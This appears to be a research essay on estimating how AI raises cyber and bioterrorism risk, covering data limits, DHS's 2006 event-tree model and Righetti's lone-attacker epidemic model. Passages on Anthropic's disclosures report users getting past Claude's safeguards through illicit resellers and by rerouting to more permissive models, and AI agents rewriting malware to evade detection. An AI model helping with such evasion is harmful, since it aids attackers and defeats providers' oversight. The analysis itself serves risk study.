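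Some successful attacks go unnoticed too. Hackers in Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign against American infrastructure, kept their access for up to five years before anyone discovered them. Spies who copy a file leave the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and records of theft and extortion are therefore better than records of espionage.

A known total limits the product of a chain's factors but doesn't determine each factor. Suppose a crime costs $10 million a year and each success costs $10,000. There must be 1,000 successes a year, but they could come from 10,000 attempts with a 10% success probability or from 100,000 attempts with 1%. AI that made every attempt succeed would multiply the harm by ten in the first case and by a hundred in the second. Anterola and colleagues had this problem in their cyber model. They used GovAI's $500 billion as a rough anchor for total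 harm, but had to estimate the attack volumes and success probabilities using their own judgement.

### Can anyone back-test a cyber model?

A back-test checks a model's estimates against what later happened. It needs a forecast specific enough to be wrong and data good enough to reveal the error. The ransomware model does badly on the first requirement because its 90% interval for yearly losses is so wide that almost any outcome would fit.

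Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on worldwide damage from cybercrime is too incomplete for anyone to directly detect gradual increases caused by AI. The upper end of their own estimate is ten times the lower end, which is too wide a range to reveal the 20% increase they are concerned with.

A series that misses 90% of crimes can still reveal a trend if it misses the same share every year. But reporting habits, definitions and the mix of crimes all change, as the fall from 30% to 14% in the FBI data illustrates. A rare, very large attack could also dominate any one year's losses.

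Modellers could test some factors in a risk model more easily than its estimate of total losses. Companies track how many ransomware victims pay, how much they pay and what recovery costs, so a researcher could compare experts' forecasts of these factors with the next year's figures. Nobody keeps comparable records of the number of attempts or of most steps within an attack, which are the factors AI seems most likely to change.

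### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

A large change can become visible within weeks. Japanese companies must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), a staff article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, describes fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. September had 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October, and the figures were in the news by the end of October. By comparison, the FBI's figures for losses in 2025 came out in April 2026.

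The speed is possible because the commission counts reports, which arrive long before anyone knows the cost. But one attack can lead to many reports. On 13 November, a single attack on the Japanese company Plaid led to breaches at about 2,200 of the companies using its service, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). That is more than the 2,094 reports the commission received from April to mid-October. Multiple reports of one attack can't explain the whole rise, though, because a private survey that counted breaches at the service providers themselves found fewer than 10 a month until the summer and 52 in November.

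The first signs in Britain were less clear. At the start of November the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements cover slightly different things, but they suggest that the agency needed a month or two to recognize the change.

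The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which dates AI-enabled campaigns against infrastructure and government to October or earlier. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Neither the FBI nor the NCSC gave a count, so modellers can't use their statements to check forecasts of how much attacks would rise.

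It is even harder to establish how much of the rise AI caused. At September's rate, Japan would have received about 160 reports in the first 16 days of October, about 670 fewer than it did. AI may not have caused all of the excess, since some companies may have found older break-ins because they checked after seeing the news, and others were customers of the same hacked supplier. But if AI was already adding attacks in September, as the NCSC's dating suggests it was in Britain, September's rate is too high a baseline and the excess understates AI's effect.

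Evidence that attackers used AI doesn't show that AI caused the attacks, because some of those attackers would have attacked anyway. The NCSC said that the automated tools exploit no new kinds of weakness but work faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than people. This suggests that AI has mainly increased the rate of attempted attacks. The agency also described these attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so detected attacks may have grown faster than attacks overall.

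Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking several indicators for each major type of cybercrime, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in fraud operations' workforces. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had raised losses from that crime by, for example, 20%. The panel would have more evidence than the nine experts in the ransomware study, but it would still have to estimate what criminals would have done without AI.

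## Past biological attacks and the US government's 2006 risk model

The FBI receives as many complaints about cybercrime in little more than an hour as there are recorded attempts by terrorists to obtain a biological weapon. With so few attempts on record, there is no data for most factors in a risk chain. In 2006 the US government used thousands of probabilities estimated by experts instead, and in 2008 a committee of scientists advised it to stop using the resulting model. The committee and the government disagreed partly about arithmetic, but mostly about whether a modeller can treat an attacker's choice as a random event.

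### How many attempts have there been?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compares several historical counts to find a baseline for a model of an epidemic started by one attacker. Most come from a University of Maryland database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another comes from a 2001 review by Seth Carus, an American specialist in biological weapons, which covers the twentieth century.

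| Count | Cases | Obtained a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Database, all four types of weapon | 581 | 263 (45%) |
| Database, biological only | 130 | 26 (20%) |
| Database, biological, individuals only | 48 | 10 (21%) |
| Carus, terrorists interested in biological weapons | 14 | 8 (57%) |

Success here means acquiring a weapon, whether or not it hurt anyone. Even by this standard, biological attempts succeeded less often than the other attempts in the database, which succeeded 53% of the time.

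Narrower definitions leave far fewer cases. Elsewhere, Righetti takes only 13 cases from the same database for people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A separate list has about two people with science degrees who might have switched to an agent that causes epidemics. A broader definition can raise the death toll. For example, a count of terrorists excludes Rhodesia's state chemical and biological weapons programme, which killed hundreds of people in the 1970s.

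Many attempts also never enter a database. Ricin, a plant toxin, has been involved in about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists Righetti interviewed thought that more than ten people a year set out to use it, over 30 times that rate.

If the missing attempts all failed, the recorded attempt rate is too low and the recorded success probability is too high, but the two errors cancel when the factors are multiplied. They no longer cancel once the model includes AI, because better technical help could turn people who would have failed into successful attackers. A modeller who doesn't know about the unrecorded failures will therefore underestimate the possible uplift.

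### One success in three attempts

One of the three cases that dominate discussions of bioterrorism took place in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned diners at ten restaurants in Oregon, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody, and they failed to take control of the county. Health officials at first blamed the restaurants' staff and learned only a year later that there had been an attack, so even an attack that makes hundreds of people ill can go unrecorded for a time.

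Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological releases in the early 1990s caused no known casualties. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, was chemical. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent them, but he died before any trial.

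How many of the three succeeded? *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post that lists past attacks, counts the Oregon poisoning as a success because the group managed to deploy the agent, whatever became of its political aims. Other definitions give other answers:

| Definition of success | Successes in three attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody fell ill | 2 | 9% to 99% |
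| Somebody died | 1 | 1% to 91% |
| An epidemic began | 0 | 0% to 71% |

These intervals contain every success rate that fits the result reasonably well. In the middle row, if the true rate were below about 1%, three attempts would produce a death less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 91%, they would produce two or more failures less than 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is hard to rule out, so the data give a modeller almost no basis for settling on "one in three".

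The calculation also treats the three cases as repeated trials of the same thing, which they weren't. One group was a religious commune, another was a cult with a fortune of at least half a billion dollars, and the third attacker was probably a professional who worked with the agent every day. One failure and one success are weak evidence that expertise matters more than money. The cases are also famous partly because of what happened in them, so they aren't a fair sample of attempts. Even the number of attempts is unclear, since Aum's releases could count as one failure or as several.

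Larger counts give narrower intervals. For the 26 successes in 130 attempts, the interval is about 14% to 28%. This is a fairly precise estimate of how often terrorists obtain some biological agent, but a modeller wants to know how often they cause mass deaths.

Estimates of the attempt rate are similarly uncertain. Righetti counts about two events in 30 years that resemble an attempt to start an epidemic. At the same 95% confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from one every four years to one every 124 years.

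### What an AI company can see

AI companies might notice attempts that the police miss, because would-be attackers could be putting their questions to the companies' products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five biological cases, and the company knows of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private firm.

In the first case, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to find changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Anthropic's model, Claude, from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In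 the third, a customer of an illicit reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, and their stated aims were mostly medical.

None of these five cases is an attempt in the sense used in a risk chain. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that users do not announce a wish to kill everybody, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the cases before publication, was more alarmed and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work (The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).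 A modeller could count zero or more would-be attackers in these cases, depending on whose reading they adopt.

The number of cases also doesn't show how often such cases occur, because Anthropic selected them as illustrations and a more thorough search would find more. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases exclude people who use other companies' models or run a downloaded model on their own computers. Because they involve professional researchers, several of them with state support, they offer little evidence about lone amateurs.

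The cases are a bit more useful as evidence of uplift. They show that AI can write a specialist grant application in an hour, and that some scientists value this kind of help enough to evade Anthropic's controls. But Anthropic judged its AI's help in the bird flu case to be mainly clerical, and nobody knows how much the researcher would have achieved without it.

The outcomes are known in the cyber cases that Anthropic published alongside these. One group of criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Others broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic could follow these attacks because the criminals used Claude to carry them out. In biology, the company can observe some of the reading, planning and writing, but not the laboratory work.

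### Thousands of probabilities for each agent

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had even less evidence to work from in 2006, because most of the 28 biological agents it wanted to rank by risk had never been used in a terrorist attack. A 2004 presidential directive required an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on defence. DHS hired Battelle, a research contractor, to build the risk model.

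Battelle used an event tree, a method that engineers developed for studying accidents in nuclear reactors. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes a tree with 17 stages. The tree begins with how often a terrorist group starts an attack, branches into eight kinds of target and 28 agents, and continues through the group's preparations and the authorities' chances to intervene. Each branch has a conditional probability, and a complete path through the tree is a scenario. An agent's risk is the sum, over all its scenarios, of each scenario's probability multiplied by its expected deaths.

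The 2006 model is a risk chain with many branches. The first stage gives the attempt rate, the later stages give the probability of success, and a separate set of models estimates the harm per success. In theory, the tree for a single biological agent could have 350 million paths and need at least 5,448 different probabilities, but many paths ended early, and the largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. By comparison, the nine experts in the ransomware study struggled with 50 estimates per round.

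The experts who supplied the probabilities were mostly Battelle's own staff, according to the National Research Council. They gave ranges as well as best guesses, and a Monte Carlo simulation drew 500 complete sets of probabilities for each agent.

A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands. If every scenario in the largest tree had that probability and killed 50,000 people, the whole tree would add up to about one expected death. So either the estimated risk for that tree's agent was tiny, or a few scenarios with much higher probabilities accounted for nearly all of it. Outsiders can't tell which, because DHS divided every agent's risk by the total for all agents and didn't report the total.

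### Why the committee rejected the model

DHS had asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, to review the method. In an interim report in early 2007, the council called the method "adequate but incomplete". But in its final report in 2008, the council advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS had fixed the faults.

One fault of the model was that it divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents. The committee imagined that the country cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds by installing cheap detectors and training people to shelter. None of the published figures would change. They also wouldn't change if AI tripled the danger from every agent, so a ranking of this kind is useless for measuring uplift. Its figures also can't be compared with the risk from cyberattacks or anything else outside the list.

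Another problem was a mistake in the formula for repeated attacks. Suppose a group has succeeded once and has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack. The expected number of attacks is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. The original formula gave 1.25. When the committee pointed this out, Battelle sent a new formula that gave 91. Since the model multiplied deaths by this number, its death estimates could be nearly ten times too low or too high.

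The committee also thought that most of the effort spent on ranges was wasted, and recommended asking experts for one probability per branch. If an expert thinks a branch's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected number of deaths is the same as if the expert had simply said 20%. This is correct for a single branch, but multiplying averages along a chain of branches works only if the experts' errors at different steps are uncorrelated. Dropping the ranges also hides how much the estimate could change with more information.

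DHS contested much of this. In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) admitted only one mathematical error and said it had no effect on the results. DHS added that officials had asked for relative risks, and that removing the division by the total would take the "push of a button". The committee had also objected that the epidemic model needed data that don't exist for many of the agents. DHS replied that the committee had criticised a model proposed for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 version had used such a model for only six of the 28 agents.

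These faults were all fixable. The committee's main objection would have remained even if every formula had been right.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Terrorists may study defenses and attack where they will do the most damage, whereas a reactor valve fails without choosing when or where. The committee therefore argued that the analysis should calculate the probability of an attacker's choice from what the attacker wants and can see. DHS had instead asked experts to estimate that probability and used it as an input.

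Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people at one target and 900 at another, and experts give each target a 50% chance of being the one attacked. The expected death toll is 950. Now the government protects the first target so well that an attack there would kill only 100. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected toll falls to 500, and the protection appears to save 450 lives per attack. But an attacker who knows the options and wants to kill as many people as possible would switch from the first target to the second. The toll would then fall from 1,000 to 900, so the protection would save 100 lives.

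Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) argue in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This isn't quite fair to event trees. Any very specific plot is improbable beforehand, but a tree adds up the risks of all the plots it contains, so dividing a risk among many branches doesn't make the total smaller. A better criticism is that the method's probabilities don't change when the defences do.

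The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) offers three kinds of replacement model. The simplest keeps the tree but has the attacker pick the most damaging branch at each choice. In the second, the government invests in defences, the attacker observes them and chooses the worst remaining attack, and the government then uses the defences it bought to limit the damage. The third uses game theory.

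Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, took the argument further with Louis Anthony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued that even perfectly calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities, because attackers can investigate their options and may know things that the experts don't. For example, experts might correctly estimate that half of all plans of a certain type would work. If attackers can find out which half and drop the rest, every attack they launch will succeed, so 50% is the wrong probability for attacks.

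### What defenders of the DHS model replied

DHS's best reply was that terrorists in the committee's models choose the deadliest option as if they could identify it. The US government had spent years modeling biological attacks and still couldn't always predict the outcome, so a terrorist group was unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need data on which option the attackers *believe* is deadliest, and nobody has that data. In the example of the two targets, attackers who can't tell the options apart might in fact choose at random, in which case the protection would save the full 450 lives.

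DHS also denied that its experts had ignored attackers' reasoning. Intelligence analysts discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. According to DHS, one committee member agreed at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could account for an adversary's intelligence in this way.

In 2008 Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt polled risk analysts for DHS and reviewed the literature, and DHS attached their findings to its reply. They found that experts disagreed about whether event trees suit terrorism. In a 2010 journal article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues argued that no single method was likely to be enough. They weren't neutral, since Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, but their position is reasonable. A probability can express uncertainty about what an attacker will choose to do just as well as uncertainty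 about whether a valve will fail.

That answers the claim that attackers' choices can't have probabilities, but it doesn't deal with the two targets. An analyst's probability reflects the defences that exist at the time, and the assessment was meant to help decide which defences to build next. DHS could have asked its experts for new probabilities for each proposed defence, but that was hardly practical when each agent had thousands of them.

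The committee's alternative also has a gap, because it recommended deleting the stage for how often terrorists attack. Its models would estimate what a determined attacker could do, but not how many such attackers there are. The committee defended the resulting worst-case estimate as good management. It may well be, but calculating expected harm per year from a worst case per attack still requires an estimate of how often people attempt attacks.

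*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a later paper by Rios and Rios Insua, describes a method in which the defender models the attacker's decision while uncertain about the attacker's aims and beliefs. The defender solves the attacker's problem many times, with different assumptions about those aims and beliefs, to get a probability for each choice the attacker could make. This makes the probabilities an output, as the committee wanted, and allows for ignorant attackers, as DHS wanted, but the assumptions still come from experts.

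DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable" (DHS). Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in the 2008 assessment would alter their verdict on the method.

### Cyberattackers adapt too

The objection applies at least as much to cyberattacks, where attackers adapt quickly and their adaptation is well documented. In one case Anthropic disclosed, a Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they couldn't. A modeller who assumed that a new detection tool would stop a fixed share of that group's attacks would soon be wrong.

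Less sophisticated criminals adapt by switching targets. If a ransomware group can make 200 attempts a year and one company fixes its systems, the group will use those attempts on other companies. The fix therefore reduces total losses by less than it reduces that company's risk. The SaferAI ransomware model can't represent this because it keeps defences constant.

Even so, fixed probabilities are less of a problem in cyber models, because attacks are frequent enough to keep measuring. A success rate calculated from last month's attacks already reflects how attackers responded to last month's defences. If criminals find a way around a new defence, the rate will rise again, and the model will be wrong only until the new data arrives and someone updates it. Biological models can't be corrected this way, since decades may pass before anyone observes how attackers responded to a new vaccine or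 detector.

AI companies' safeguards are also defences that attackers can observe. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya request, the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. A risk chain that removed Claude's uplift for these users would overstate the ban's effect, because Claude should be compared with the next best model they could reach. The bird flu researcher continued with two of Anthropic's weaker models, which the stricter filters didn't cover, so the safeguard didn't prevent the research but probably reduced the uplift.

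## A model of an epidemic started by one attacker

Righetti's model for GovAI has only six factors, so a reader can multiply them by hand and question them one at a time. The US government's 2006 model needed thousands of probabilities for each biological agent. Righetti's model estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, rising to about 1% if AI becomes good enough at coaching amateurs.

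In this model, a lone attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, who takes no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic is an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, so it covers only part of the total biological risk. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make more difference to the outcome.

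The first four factors differ between three types of people: biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Official statistics on degrees and wealth |
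| Share able to make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Judgement, guided by a survey |
| Share of those who get past real-world obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Reference classes and judgement |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Reference classes, case studies and judgement |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Judgement, mostly from private interviews |
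| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Records of natural epidemics |

A reference class is a set of past events used to estimate the frequency of an event that lacks its own record.

### Who could do it?

To estimate the number of people, Righetti starts with American statistics on university degrees. About 2,600 people a year earn a doctorate that probably teaches them relevant laboratory skills. The model counts the equivalent of 16 years of these graduates, rather than the 45 years of a working life, because universities awarded fewer of these degrees in the past and old skills go out of date. It assumes that 60% of these people could afford the equipment and that the world has 3.5 times as many of them as the United States. The product is about 87,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after rounding and comparing it with a consulting firm's private figures.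 Although this is one of the two factors with the best data, its 90% interval runs from 40,000 to 400,000.

The evidence for the share of people able to make a virus is much weaker. Righetti knew of no published experiment on how well amateurs do at such laboratory work. In 2024, Rose and colleagues had asked 12 experts, who gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices at most 5%. One rough check used the error rates of surgeons. If a procedure has 14 difficult steps, each with a 3% chance of a mistake, about 65% of attempts will contain no mistake.

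The most detailed guide is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year.

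Turning these answers into one percentage requires an estimate of how long attackers keep trying. Righetti estimated that roughly half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. The estimate is based on the survey and on case studies of bomb plots and of people who sought biological weapons, and Righetti compared it with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Combining the survey's own answers on persistence and success gives a success rate of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates, and most of the graduates' successes come from the few who would persist for at least a year. AI would raise the graduates' rate much only if it made success possible within three to six months, which more of them are willing to spend.

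The third factor accounts for people who could make a virus in a well-equipped laboratory but would fail outside one, for example because the police caught them. The reference classes mainly set limits on its value. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists (78%), but they had more resources than a lone attacker, and the list probably over-represents successes. Two of 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War (6%) injured the president, but presidents are unusually well protected. Terrorists obtained a biological weapon in 20% of recorded attempts. Almost any plausible value lies between 6% and 78%, so choosing one within that range is a matter of judgement.

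Righetti then raised the estimate for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, because they are probably more capable than average. The report's text gives the adjusted figure for amateurs as 50%, but its detailed tables use 26% and its summary table gives about 33%.

### How many people would try?

The fourth factor is the share of people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti compared this share with the rates of several kinds of violence.

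| Comparison | Rate per million people a year | How Righetti used it |
|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3 | Epidemic attacks are over ten times rarer |
| Forecasts for non-experts in the survey | 0.1 | Upper limit |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 0.08 | Epidemic attacks are over ten times rarer |
| Graduates who sought biological weapons | 0.01 | Roughly right |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.0025 | Roughly right |
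| People who act on beliefs that could justify an epidemic | 0.0005 | Probably too low |

The last row comes from a longer calculation. It starts with the number of Americans whose beliefs might lead them to welcome an epidemic, estimated partly from the sizes of Reddit forums. It then multiplies that number by the share of other extremists who turn to violence.

None of these comparisons is very close. A pilot can crash a plane on impulse, whereas starting an epidemic takes months of work. People who plot to kill a president have one target and may not want to kill strangers. Even if good records give the rate of one kind of violence, deciding that another kind is ten times rarer is a judgement.

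The report is also inconsistent on this factor. Its main text gives the rate of plots against presidents as 32 per 400 million person-years, while its appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix is right, since 32 plots over almost 80 years in a population of about 175 million adults is roughly one per 400 million person-years. The main text's figure is 32 times too high. The appendix also averages the different methods and concludes that about one person in a billion would try each year, or 0.001 per million. The model uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, which is 30 times higher.

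If all three groups' rates were 30 times lower, the annual risk would be about 0.005% instead of 0.15%. The choice between two of Righetti's own estimates of intent therefore changes the risk more than AI does, since AI raises it only sevenfold in the model's main scenario.

Applying the rates to everyone in the three groups, whether or not they could succeed, gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, mostly by people without a science degree. The public record has about two comparable cases in 30 years. The rates are therefore much too high unless nearly all attempts go unrecorded, which is roughly what some specialists believe about ricin.

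The model also assumes that biologists with a doctorate are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as other science graduates. Righetti reasons that they are more aware of the possibility and that people with better odds of success have more reason to try. The suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a professional. But some reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are more successful in life and less prone to extremism. This disagreement matters because biologists with a doctorate account for about three-quarters of the model's risk without AI.

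### Multiplying the factors

The fifth factor is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic. The model assigns a 40% chance that some known virus could still cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. These multiply to 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%. The evidence is mostly private conversations with experts, and the report omits some of the reasoning as too sensitive. The survey helped little because answers on whether a suitable virus exists fell into a high and a low cluster, so an average would match few respondents' views.

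Multiplying the first five factors for each group gives the annual risk of an epidemic. For biologists with a doctorate:

150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million × 20% = about 0.12% a year

The AI scenario assumes that future systems pass two tests. In the first, a laboratory trial, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza. In the second, graduates use AI to write attack plans, and a panel of security specialists rates the plans satisfactory.

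| Annual risk of an epidemic | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.13% |

These totals are close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%, which come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The report's summary table labels the third factor as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but a more detailed table shows that the values are success rates. Reading the summary table's 67% for biologists with a doctorate and 33% for everyone else as failure rates gives 0.17% without AI, which is close to the published figure, but 2.4% with AI. This mistake understates the risk from biologists with a doctorate and overstates the risk from everyone else. The two errors nearly cancel without AI, but not with AI, because most of the risk then comes from people without a doctorate.

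For the same reason, the conflict between 26% and 50% hardly matters for the risk without AI. Using 50% for both groups of amateurs would raise that risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%, but it would raise the risk with AI from 1.1% to almost 2%.

### Where the increase comes from

The laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes that Righetti makes in the AI scenario, the rise in graduates' ability from 1% to 11%. That rise alone would increase the annual risk from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the total increase.

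The other changes are assumptions about what would follow. The model doubles the ability of biologists with a doctorate, to 40%, and raises everyone else's tenfold, to 1%. It also makes graduates and everyone else twice as likely to try, because better odds might attract more people. This greater willingness to try accounts for nearly half of the increase, and no laboratory trial could measure it.

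The assumption is plausible, but any specific figure for it is hard to defend. Some reviewers of the model thought that raising intent was too speculative and left it unchanged. But if AI does make such attacks more tempting, leaving this out would also be a mistake, because the effects of greater ability and greater intent multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' ability is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent is raised to one per million. They exceed 100,000 if both are raised.

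AI help with planning an attack doesn't directly change any number in the model. The share of people who get past real-world obstacles stays at 26%, even though one of the two tests is about planning. Righetti assumes that the help with planning is cancelled out because AI would also get less capable people through the laboratory stage, and they would be worse at everything that follows. It is sensible to account for who reaches the later stages, but nothing shows that the two effects are the same size.

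### Deaths and the tail

No attack has caused an epidemic, so the sixth factor is estimated from natural ones. Righetti compared studies of epidemics since 1600, a version limited to modern data, and forecasts from the survey. Most of these sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. In most of the sources, a few very rare events account for more than half of the average. Cirillo and Taleb had the same difficulty with their list of epidemics.

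An attack might also kill more or fewer people than a typical natural epidemic. Attackers would try to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely, but they might choose whichever virus is easiest to make. The biosecurity experts in the survey thought epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the historical data imply.

The model's 90% interval for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million. It uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives a median of about 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the table. The highest 5% of draws account for about 40% of that average.

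The published results don't match a simple multiplication because they are medians of the simulation, and the size of the worst draws doesn't affect a median. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths would mean an average of 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000, rising to 14,000 with AI.

The range around these estimates is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it, about 250-fold in each case. It is this wide because it combines two uncertain quantities. The annual probability of an epidemic has a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, which is seventyfold, and the number of deaths if one occurs has a hundredfold interval. The combined range is narrower than the seven-thousandfold that multiplying these would give, because both quantities rarely take extreme values in the same draw.

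Expected harm is an average, so the medians understate it. If the simulated results follow roughly the same kind of curve, the average is 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without AI and perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 with it, at least four times the published figures. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per death. Using averages would put the cost above $400 billion, which also affects the policy conclusion.

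A further scenario, in which AI also helps attackers identify a more dangerous virus, shows how much expected deaths depend on the largest epidemics. The annual risk of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the upper end of the interval for deaths rises from 10 million to 100 million, and median expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Nearly all of the increase in expected deaths comes from the size of the epidemic, which no trial can test.

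### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. The specialists included Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorists' use of unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written sceptically about biological threats. Righetti asked the reviewers to spend about five hours on the model and to estimate every factor and the overall results. Their overall estimates could differ from the product of their factors if they thought the model had missed something. As in a Delphi study, they could revise their answers in a second round.

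The 11 reviewers' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, compared with the model's 0.15% and 1.05%. Their median estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 a year without AI and 8,000 with it. These estimates are close to the model's for such an uncertain subject, but the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own. People tend to stay near a number they have just seen, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had made their estimates independently.

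The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On some factors, one reviewer's whole 90% interval lay above another's. The intervals also widened along the chain, typically spanning a factor of about ten for the number of people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

The specialists expected less from AI than Righetti did. They thought it would raise the number of people able to make a virus from 75,000 to 350,000, while in the model the number rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Their estimate of the annual risk tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If the risk triples and epidemics are no milder, expected deaths should triple too. The mismatch can arise because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, and the specialist who gave the median answer to one question may not have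 given it to another.

Several reviewers doubted that real-world obstacles should have their own factor, and one couldn't separate them from success in the laboratory. Another wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". This supports the critics who would rather ask experts for the total.

### Asking about epidemics directly

Williams and colleagues did ask the participants in their survey for the total chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments.

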